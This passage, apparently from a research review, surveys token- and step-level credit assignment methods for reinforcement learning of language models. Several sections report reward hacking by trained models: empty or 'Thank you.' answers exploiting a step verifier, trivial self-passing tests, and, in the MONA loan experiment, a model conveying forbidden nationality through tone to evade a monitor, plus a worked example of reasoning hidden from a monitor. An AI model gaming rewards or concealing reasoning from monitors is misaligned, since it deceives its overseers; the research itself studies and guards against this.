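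It is less clear that a model trained on complete answers can score prefixes. The reward model learns from pairs of answers, and its loss depends only on the scores at their final tokens, so it isn't trained to produce any particular score halfway through a sentence. Li and colleagues treat the scores there as a running evaluation, but an unfinished sentence may get a low score because it is unfinished, and the full stop would then get the credit for ending it. Even a fair score for the text so far may not match the prefix's value, which depends on what the policy will write next. RUDDER's network and typical ORMs have an advantage because they are trained at every position.

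In the RED experiments, GPT-4 compared answers from Llama, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with answers from the same models before reinforcement learning. For Llama, the margin of wins over losses rose from 2 percentage points with ordinary PPO to 39 with RED. For Llama 3 it barely changed, from 12.5 to 13, and for Qwen2.5 it fell from 6.5 to 5, although the reward model's scores rose for all three models. Attention shares did worse than ordinary PPO with both Llama models.

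Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token rewards while keeping their total fixed. RED still beat a single final reward when the noise was as large as the normal variation between token rewards. The method can evidently help without accurate credit for each token, so its success is weak evidence that the credit is accurate. Li and colleagues themselves doubt that token-level scores can properly reward steps of reasoning.

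### The direction of the reward model's gradient

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DATC, which uses the reward model to estimate whether making a token more likely would raise the score. DATC starts from GRPO's shared advantage $A$ and adjusts how much of it each token gets.

A reward model reads each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient of the score with respect to those numbers gives a rough estimate of how other tokens in the same place would change the score. DATC converts these estimates into a direction $g_t$ for the policy's logits, the raw scores that determine its token probabilities. Moving the logits along $g_t$ should raise the reward. A second direction, $k_t$, makes the token that the policy actually wrote more likely. The product of the two and the resulting advantage are

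$$d_t = g_t \cdot k_t, \qquad \tilde A_t = A \cdot T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} e^{A d_s/\tau}},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. If three tokens have $d_t$ of 1, 0 and −1, with $A = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, their weights are 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27. With $A = -1$ the order reverses, so the penalty falls mainly on the token that the reward model's gradient counts against. The weights average 1 and are always positive. A bad token in a good response therefore still becomes more likely, only by less.

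The policy's confidence also affects the credit. If only two tokens are possible, $d_t$ equals $2p(1-p)^2D$, where $p$ is the probability of the token written and $D$ is its estimated reward advantage over the other, in GRPO's standardised units. At $p = 0.5$ this is $0.25D$, and at $p = 0.99$ it is about $0.0002D$.

The gradient is reliable only for small changes to an embedding, and replacing a word makes a large one. It is also computed with the later text held fixed, and correcting step 3 of the rectangle solution may not raise the reward if the later steps still build on the mistake. *RUDDER* rejects gradients as a measure of credit for a related reason: they measure the effect of slightly changing an action and can miss what the action contributed.

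The table compares methods used to train the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It gives each method's win rate against reference answers on two automated benchmarks. P2T also uses the reward model's gradient, but to estimate the effect of replacing a token.

| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| P2T | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| RED | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| DATC | 49.6 | 39.3 |
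| DATC with its weights shuffled among tokens | 32.6 | 27.0 |

Shuffling DATC's weights keeps the same set of weights but puts them on the wrong tokens, and it removed the whole gain. This is good evidence that it matters which tokens DATC gives each weight to. RED's poor result suggests that its prefix scores don't transfer well to every reward model and training algorithm.

In three other settings, DATC's gains on AlpacaEval were smaller, at 0.9, 2.9 and 5.5 points. The 0.9-point gain is within the variation between DATC's three runs. DATC took 6% to 9% more GPU time than GRPO, and it requires a reward model that divides text into the same tokens as the policy.

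### Where the policy is uncertain

Other methods need no reward model and look for tokens where the policy had a real choice. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measure this by entropy,

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j},$$

where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of candidate token $j$. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. In about a million tokens written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, half the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.67. Words such as "however", "since" and "suppose" had the highest average entropy.

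The team then trained three models with DAPO but updated only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Compared with updating every token, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 66.6% to 70.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model, from 61.4% to 64.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model, and from 53.7% to 54.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Updating only the other 80% of tokens did much worse.

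Tokens that the policy was almost certain to pick can have only tiny advantages, so dropping them should lose little. But high entropy doesn't mean that a choice mattered. A policy may be equally likely to write "so" or "thus", with no effect on the answer. The remaining tokens also all get the same advantage, which is that of the whole response.

Later tests give mixed support. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, compared training on the high-entropy tokens with training on a random fifth of tokens, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Average accuracy was 34.4% with all tokens, 34.4% with the high-entropy ones and 33.7% with random ones, differences within the variation between runs. Training on a random fifth of the tokens can therefore work about as well as training on all of them. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026), with three runs per method, found that high-entropy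 tokens consistently beat random ones in text-only reasoning but did about as well as random ones in models that also read images. The large gains for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models remain the best evidence for the method, and neither test explains them.

Researchers also disagree about which words the method selects. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly line breaks and terms such as "sqrt" and "times". Words that redirect the reasoning, such as "But" and "Wait", were common among the tokens with the lowest probability. However, *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) warns that favouring improbable tokens can add noise to the gradient and destabilise training.

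Entropy is an imperfect measure of how close a decision is, because it can be high even when one token is the clear favourite. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and 300 others share the remaining 0.3 equally, the entropy is 2.3 nats, more than three times that of an even choice between two tokens. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the gap between the two highest probabilities. A close decision gets up to four times the credit of a confident one when the response has a positive advantage, and as little as a quarter of the penalty when the advantage is negative.

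That second rule keeps alternatives open for the policy, but it assigns blame poorly. If a close decision led to the wrong answer, most of the penalty falls on other tokens.

A 2-billion-parameter model averaged 36.0% accuracy with the method and 29.4% with GRPO, and the method scored higher with all five samples of training problems. Its answers were also nearly three times as long, and across all ten runs the models that wrote longer answers scored higher. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of length. Length may also explain part of the gains in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, where selecting tokens made answers 24% to 61% longer.

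### Shapley values

A different approach borrows from cooperative game theory, where players have to divide a joint payoff. For reasoning, each step is treated as a player. A player's Shapley value is the average amount they add to the payoff over all the orders in which the players could join.

Suppose a model succeeds 0% of the time with neither step A nor step B, 20% with A alone, 40% with B alone, and 100% with both.

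| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B, then A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the model wrote A first, the change in value would give A only 0.2, because this method considers only the order in which the model wrote the steps. Zhang lists three properties of Shapley values: the credits add up to the total reward, interchangeable steps get equal credit, and a step that never adds anything gets none. Shapley values are the only credits that have these three properties and also add across rewards, meaning that when two rewards are summed, each step's credit is the sum of its credits under each reward.

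Shapley values can differ from credit by replacement. If either step alone were enough for success, each would have a Shapley value of 0.5, although removing just one would not change the outcome.

The calculation needs a score for every combination of steps, which is 1,024 scores for ten steps and more than a million for twenty. Many combinations also make little sense as text. In the rectangle solution, "Therefore w = 6" has no basis without the equation before it, so the score without that equation partly reflects the incoherence of the text.

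To account for the order of reasoning, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SSVPO*, rearrange a solution's steps into alternative chains and measure what each step adds. These measurements approximate the average over all orders, which for ten steps would cover about 3.6 million arrangements. Rearranging could still undervalue a step that needs an earlier premise, since the step adds little wherever that premise comes later. Across seven benchmarks, the method beat GRPO, VinePPO and segment-level credit, improving accuracy by up to 11.6%. It also used up to 18.1% fewer tokens, because steps with zero credit show where a solution can be shortened.

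Another way to limit the number of combinations is to group the parts. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) gives credit to segments of text in recommendation tasks using Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players in groups.

Replacing a sentence avoids the broken text that deletion produces. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) replaces each sentence with variants and measures how the reward model's score for the complete response changes. It uses these changes to divide the reward among sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. It starts with sentences because people judge claims and refusals, not isolated tokens, and because splitting a noisy score too finely can amplify its errors. But as with attention weights, every share has the same sign as the total, so a harmful sentence in a well-rated response still receives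 a positive reward.

### Several rewards at once

Some tasks have several checkers, each depending on a different part of the response. A model that writes database queries might get one reward for using the required format and another for a query that returns the right result. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, standardises each reward separately within the group but still gives every token in a response the same sum.

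Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, send each reward mainly to the tokens it concerns. Their method, MRTPO, runs the finished response through the policy again with the information that all the checkers use, such as the required format and a reference query. It then repeats this without the information for reward $k$. If removing that information changes the policy's predictions at token $t$, the token is probably relevant to that reward. With $q_{k,t}$ as the size of the change, from 0 to 1, and $\bar q_k$ as its average over the response, the weight and the combined credit are

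$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}, \qquad S_t = \sum_k A_k w_{k,t}.$$

Here $A_k$ is the response's advantage for reward $k$, and $\beta$ sets how much of that advantage is distributed by relevance. Suppose a query has the right format ($A = +1$) but reads from a table that doesn't exist ($A = -1$). Under GDPO the two advantages cancel, so no token gets a training signal. Let $\beta = 0.5$, and let the format tags have three times the average relevance to the format reward and none to the other reward, while the reverse is true of the table name.

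| Token | From the format reward | From the result reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format tags | +2.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong table name | +0.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 |

The weights for each reward average 1, so the response keeps the same total credit as under GDPO, and only the placement of that credit changes. The comparison is therefore a fairly direct test of placement, although the weights also draw on reference queries, which GDPO uses only to compute rewards. Average accuracy on database queries rose from 67.3% to 68.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model. On instruction following, one model gained 1.2 points and another gained 0.7, but the smaller gain was within the variation between runs.

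A change in prediction shows where the checker's information would have helped, which isn't always where the reward was earned. If the policy already gives the right table name a high probability, the reference query barely changes that probability, and the name gets little of the credit for a correct result. The opposite error can occur when the reference query uses a different but equally valid wording, because the policy's predictions then change at tokens that had no effect on the result.

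## What goes wrong when a model is trained against derived labels?

An engineer can use step or token labels to choose among texts a model has already written, or to train the model to write texts that score well. Training is the harder test of the labels, because the model learns to write more of any kind of text that the labeller overrates.

Suppose a verifier scores one solution in a thousand a full point too high and gives all the others the same score. If an engineer uses it to choose among eight solutions, an overrated one is present less than 1% of the time. Now suppose a trainer uses the scores as rewards, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best policy under that objective gives each text $y$ a probability proportional to

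$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, an extra point of reward multiplies a text's weight by about 22,000, so the overrated solutions grow from 0.1% of the output to about 96%. If training stops early, their share grows less.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) saw this difference with a single verifier. They trained it on the human labels in PRM800K, and it reached an F1 of 57.5 on PROCESSBENCH, slightly better than an earlier verifier trained on the same labels. When it chose among 1,024 solutions to each competition problem, 62.6% of its choices were correct, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. They then used its step scores as rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, summing them as reinforcement learning normally does. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5%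 before training.

### Summed and minimum rewards

Adding up step scores rewards padding. Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8, which sum to 1.0. If the policy adds five harmless steps that score 0.9 each, the sum rises to 5.5, although the solution still contains the same mistake. Scoring the solution by its lowest step score would not reward this padding, because the minimum stays at −0.8.

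The sum can also favour one kind of step over another. In a training example from Cheng and colleagues, the model has to rotate a complex number. Its first three steps only discuss how to proceed, and the other six do the calculation, with mistakes. The table shows each step's score and its credit, which is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, before any baseline is subtracted.

| Step | Verifier's score | Credit with summed scores | Credit with reweighted scores |
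|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first mistake) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With summed scores, training made the planning steps more likely and the calculation less likely, so the model learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

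The last column comes from their method, PURE, which replaces each score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i$$

and then adds up the new scores as before. The weights favour low scores, so at a low temperature $\tau$ the total approaches the minimum. Jia and colleagues use similar weights to train a verifier, whereas here the verifier already exists and the weights change what the policy learns from it.

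The table uses a temperature of 1, which would not prevent padding. In the three-step example, the five extra steps would raise the total from −0.35 to +0.15. At the main experiments' temperature of 0.1, the total stays at −0.80.

PURE's results depend on how much the trainer also checks final answers. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for three Qwen2.5 models. In the last column, the model learned from step scores on every problem and from final answers on a tenth of them.

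| Starting model | Before training | Step scores only | Final answers only | Step scores and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on final answers, and runs that used step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps. Combining the two worked best. For the larger mathematics model, nearly all of the combination's five-point lead over final answers comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. The other two models' leads of 3.8 and 2.7 points are probably a better guide to the benefit of combining them.

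These figures also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out what happened later. When trained on step scores alone, the larger mathematics model began to exploit the verifier at around training step 270. Its step rewards rose while its share of correct answers fell sharply, and Cheng and colleagues saw the same problem in every run of this kind. The model had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The verifier scores each step using only the text up to and including that step, so a harmless opening can get a high score even if it is the whole response.

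The minimum may encourage such responses, because adding a step can lower it but never raise it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a similar bias in a step reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. This reward is never positive, and a step with a 90% probability receives about −0.11. Padding therefore no longer raises the total reward, but skipping a necessary step can.

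In another version of PURE, the baseline penalised solutions with more steps, and the model learned to put its whole solution into one step. The verifier then had no separate steps to score. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by changing the baseline.

Checking some final answers prevented the empty responses, but training could still collapse. When the team doubled the weight of the step scores for the general model, training collapsed at step 365, a few updates after long, repetitive responses with correct answers first appeared. The answer checker accepted these responses, and the verifier didn't penalise the repetition, which was absent from its training data. Giving zero reward to responses that a repetition detector caught helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

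### Hacking without a sum

Cheng and colleagues consider summation the main cause of this kind of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing what the trainer wanted. But it can also happen when no one adds up the step scores. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to edit film trailers. A language model scored every turn, and a turn's credit combined GRPO's advantage for the finished edit with the turn's own score, standardised against the same turn in other attempts:

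$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}.$$

Scores from later turns don't enter this formula, so extra turns can't increase the credit given to earlier ones. Even so, with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, the turn scores kept rising while the quality of the edits declined. The agent inspected more and more footage and often ran out of its allowance before delivering anything.

| Training | Average tool calls | Attempts cut off | Average score |
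|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 1.5% | 0.284 |
| Finished edits only | 52.2 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| Turn scores at a fixed weight | 165.8 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
| Turn scores phased out | 99.5 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

A judge that scored turns one at a time may have rated each inspection as sensible, but the problem was the total number of inspections, which no turn score measured. In the last row, the team lowered $\lambda$ to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50, which kept most of the early benefit and avoided most of the later damage. They chose those updates after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, so another project would have to choose its own schedule.

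Measures of similarity to human feedback can fail in the same way. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a model learned to compare responses and explain its choice, and was rewarded for critiques that resembled human ones. When the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. Also penalising irrelevant critiques worked for longer, but the model eventually repeated identical critiques, and its step reward rose while its choices got worse. The team then told the judge to check for repetition first, though this kind of fix works only for failures that someone has noticed.

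### Why DeepSeek did without process reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model mainly on rewards from programs that check answers and code. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
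- A policy will inevitably exploit a learned step verifier, and retraining the verifier takes computation and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek still found such verifiers good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but judged their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation. It cautioned that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

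The third reason applies to any learned reward, and DeepSeek also avoided outcome reward models for reasoning tasks. It used learned models to reward helpfulness and harmlessness, which no program can check, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It had found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking. The editing agent was trained in the opposite order, first on learned scores and then on the outcome reward alone. Both schedules limit how long the policy can learn to exploit the labeller's mistakes.

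### When a penalty on the answer changes the reasoning

A reward can also change text it was not intended to affect. For example, a penalty on a model's answer can change its reasoning, which developers may want to read for signs of misbehaviour.

Suppose a trainer penalises a coding model by 1 whenever it passes the tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. In half of its attempts, the model writes "the tests only check three inputs" in its reasoning before answering. It hard-codes the outputs in 60% of those attempts and 20% of the others, so the expected reward is −0.6 after the sentence, −0.2 without it, and −0.4 on average. The sentence therefore has an advantage of −0.2, and training makes it less common even though nobody judged the reasoning. The model could end up hard-coding outputs without mentioning the plan, which would leave less evidence for a monitor that reads the reasoning.

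More accurate credit assignment would not help, because −0.2 is the sentence's true advantage. The trainer has to choose to keep this penalty from the reasoning, for example by applying it only to the answer's tokens. Training would then still make hard-coding less likely after the sentence, without directly discouraging the sentence. But the model couldn't learn from this penalty to reason differently, and the penalty may still affect the reasoning indirectly, since the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer.

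Hiding the reasoning from the judge is a weaker protection. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, partly to limit interference with the reasoning. But GRPO applies one advantage to the whole output, so the summary's score still changed the probability of every reasoning token before it. DeepSeek's harmlessness reward model judged the reasoning too, so training directly rewarded or penalized its content.

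### Withholding later rewards from earlier steps

The same restriction can apply to whole steps. Most credit assignment methods try to carry a final result back to the steps that produced it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deliberately prevents this to guard against plans in which an early step, harmless by itself, sets up a later one that earns an undeserved reward. A human overseer might not recognise such a plan, but ordinary reinforcement learning can find it because the later reward reinforces the early step.

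Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ to maximise its own reward plus all expected later ones:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} r(s_j, a_j)\Big].$$

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval,

$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what actually happens. A step can therefore earn credit for a plan only if the overseer can see why the plan is good.

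The team at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the task they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

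In the loan-review task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern. When the team changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's score fell sharply. With MONA, this change made no difference, and the model scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

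In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and collected the reward twice, while an agent trained with MONA did not.

The loan experiment shows most directly how a later reward can change earlier text. The reward for the decision reinforced summaries that led to good decisions, and those summaries conveyed the forbidden information. The monitor's penalty had little effect. When the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, the model still hid it in the tone.

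In another loan experiment, the team let a frozen model finish each review and used the result as the approval for the summary, much as some methods label steps by sampling continuations. The hack returned because a summary with the right tone led the frozen model to the profitable decision. Farquhar and colleagues therefore exclude from MONA any approval based on actual outcomes, including labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*. Those labels measure how useful a step turns out to be, and a step that sets up a hack can be very useful. A person who judges steps without seeing the result can still supply MONA's approval.

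MONA reduces performance when the overseer can't follow the best plan. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. In the grid world, the agent also needed to plan further ahead when the overseer's foresight was poor, and hacking became possible again at these longer horizons. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose hacks developers could still detect and correct.

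The method also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still hard-code the expected outputs when it wrote the code. Training also still rewards bad steps that look good to the overseer. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but the overseer still has to judge them correctly.

### Token labels in safety training

Training on derived labels carries less risk when the model can't search for new text that the labeller gets wrong. Li and colleagues tested this kind of training with their FineHarm monitor, which scores how harmful each token is. They started from DPO, which trains a model on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Ordinary DPO makes the whole rejected response less likely, including its harmless sentences. In their version, the monitor's score $s_t$, between 0 and 1, weights each token of the rejected response, which then enters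 the loss as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\, r_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the token's log-ratio score, as in Yuan and colleagues' method. Ordinary DPO sums these scores without weights. A token that the monitor scores at 0.02 gets a fiftieth of the downward push of one scored at 1.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without safety training, and GPT-4.1 graded its responses from 1 to 10. Averaged over five categories of harm, the harmlessness score was 5.9 with token weights and 4.9 with ordinary DPO. Helpfulness was slightly lower with token weights, at 5.42 against 5.61. The monitor's labels are noisy, but the policy had little opportunity to exploit the noise because the monitor scored only existing responses.

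Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. It also doesn't show that the weights fell on the right tokens. Since the weights are at most 1, they weaken the overall push against rejected responses, and that alone could change the results. Shuffling the weights among the tokens, as Hu and colleagues did for DATC, would separate this effect from the effect of which tokens get which weights.

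## When is finer credit worth its cost?

DeepSeek judged that step verifiers weren't worth the computation they required, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy sooner even though each of its updates took more computation. If finer credit makes each update take five times as much computation, it saves computation overall only when it cuts the number of updates by more than 80%. We can get some idea of the possible savings from theory and of the actual savings from experiments.

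### Outcome rewards in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcome rewards are not inherently much harder to learn from than step rewards. They consider a fixed collection of $n$ sequences, each with $H$ steps and one total reward between 0 and 1. Their method fits step rewards that add up to the observed totals by least squares, as in return decomposition, and then passes them to any learning algorithm that expects step rewards.

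Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the expected reward according to the fitted step rewards. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The number $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some situation and how often the policy that produced the data did so.

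Coverage of single steps can be far better than coverage of whole sequences. Suppose the old policy chose between options A and B at random for ten steps, and the new policy always chooses A. The old policy chose A all ten times in only one of every 1,024 sequences on average, so the ratio for whole sequences is 1,024. But if earlier choices don't affect the situation at each step, both policies face the same situations. The old policy chose A half the time in each of them, so $C$ is only 2.

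The theorem needs only this smaller number because sequences that pass through the same situation expose errors in the fitted rewards. Suppose one sequence's fitted rewards are 0.2 too high before a shared situation and 0.2 too low after it, while another sequence has the opposite errors. Both fitted totals are correct, but the old policy will also have produced sequences that join the first beginning to the second ending, and their fitted totals will be 0.4 too high.

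The theorem's guarantee is much weaker for text. A prefix contains every earlier choice, so different beginnings never lead to the same situation. In the ten-step example, the last prefix would make $C$ equal to 1,024 as well. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge this when they discuss token-level DPO. The usual guarantees for step rewards depend on the same coverage, so they weaken too. The theorem therefore gives little guidance on which kind of feedback works better in practice.

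For a fixed error, the bound on $n$ grows as $H^3$, so going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies it by 1,000. Theorists regard this as mild because exponential growth would be far worse, but someone training a model may be unable to collect a thousand times as much data. The bound is an upper limit, so training with outcome rewards may require much less data.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the fitted rewards fall on the right steps, because potential shaping can move reward between steps without changing any sequence's total reward.

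The same paper has a result in favour of finer credit when a trainer can sample completions. Using the advantages of any fixed policy as step rewards leads to the same best policy as the original reward, but using its success rates may not. Suppose route A has a 50% chance of success after its first step under the fixed policy, but the best second step makes success certain. Route B has an 80% chance after both steps. The success rates add up to 1.5 for A and 1.6 for B, so a policy that maximises their sum takes the worse route. An advantage is the change in success rate over a step, so the intermediate rates cancel and each route's total is its final success rate minus the same starting rate. Route A therefore has the higher total.

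Learning from a fixed dataset is also easier than online reinforcement learning, where the policy has to find informative sequences itself. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, gives an algorithm whose data needs still grow only polynomially with sequence length if a suitable coverage measure is small. But it also constructs a two-step task in which learning from outcome rewards requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, the amount grows only with the square of that number. Fitting step rewards first and then using them to guide exploration, as the method for fixed data would suggest, can leave the learner collecting data that never correct its mistakes. Step rewards can therefore greatly reduce the data needed on some tasks, and sequence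 length alone does not determine which tasks these are.

### How fair are the comparisons?

Experiments could answer questions that theory leaves open, but many don't compare methods on equal terms. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang examined the reporting in 42 papers on credit assignment.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that gives whole-sequence credit | 40 |
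| Test that removes or changes the credit method | 39 |
| Same model, data and budget for the methods compared | 19 in full, 21 in part |
| Extra cost of the credit method, in numbers | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Most credit methods use additional computation. If a method doubles the computation per update, a fair test would give GRPO twice as many answers per question or twice as many updates. A comparison with equal numbers of updates may show that the credit is useful, but not that it is the best use of the computation.

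Repeated training matters because many of the reported gains are only a point or two, and two runs of the same method can easily differ by that much. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training, compared with nine of the 27 on agents. Seven other papers repeated only the evaluation, which measures variation from sampling test answers but not variation between training runs. The 42 papers are not a random sample of the field, and a method may work even if its paper leaves something unreported.

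The 39 tests of the credit method mostly show whether a component helps, not whether the credit is right. If removing a component lowers accuracy, the component helped, but possibly by changing the size of the updates or the length of the answers. Zhang doesn't count how many papers compared their credit with the measured effect of replacing a step. The checks on VinePPO's and TPPO's critics made a similar comparison, and shuffling DATC's weights tested their placement in another way.

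Zhang also found no systematic study of how to divide a fixed budget between more sequences with crude credit and fewer sequences with precise credit. Zhang conjectures that precise credit becomes the better use of the budget as sequences get longer. CARL, a method that updates an agent only at actions where its policy was uncertain, matched ordinary training with 72% fewer gradient updates. The agent still had to act in its environment to produce the runs, so total computation may have fallen by much less than 72%.

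### Credit for whole turns

Uniform credit is least informative in long agent runs, where sampling completions, the most direct remedy, is also slow. A mathematics model can continue from a prefix at once, but an agent first needs a working copy of its environment, and Zhang notes that resetting a browser or code sandbox can take seconds to minutes.

GiGPO (2025) assigns credit to each turn without extra runs. It starts with GRPO's comparison of whole attempts at the same task, then finds situations that several attempts reached and compares the actions taken there. Suppose an agent tries eight times to buy an item from a simulated online shop and succeeds twice. GRPO gives +1.73 to every turn of the successful attempts and −0.58 to every turn of the others. Now suppose four attempts, including both successes, reached the same page of search results by different routes. In the two successful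 attempts the agent clicked one product, and in the other two it clicked a different one. Comparing only these four attempts gives the first click +1 and the second −1. GiGPO uses both comparisons, so it penalizes the wrong click more than the sensible search before it.

TEMPO's tree also compares attempts that share a history, but only if their text is identical so far. GiGPO can match attempts that reached the same state by different routes. This kind of overlap makes coverage of single steps better than coverage of whole sequences. The GiGPO paper reported improvements over GRPO with matched training on WebShop, a simulated shop, and ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Zhang rates the evidence as strong.

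The method depends on recognising when two situations are the same. Two pages can look identical when the shopping baskets differ, and the comparison then credits a click for an earlier choice. If a situation occurs only once, as most probably do in a large software project, there is nothing to compare it with, and the turn gets only its GRPO credit.

Hindsight methods use the finished run to reconsider each action. They rest on a ratio that follows from Bayes' rule:

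$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

The left side compares how often an action $a$ occurs in successful runs through situation $s$ with how often the policy chooses it there. The right side compares the chance of success after the action with the chance before it. Suppose an agent filters the results on a page 20% of the time overall, but 50% of the time in successful runs. The ratio is 2.5, so if the chance of success on that page is 0.3, filtering raises it to 0.75, and the action has an advantage of 0.45.

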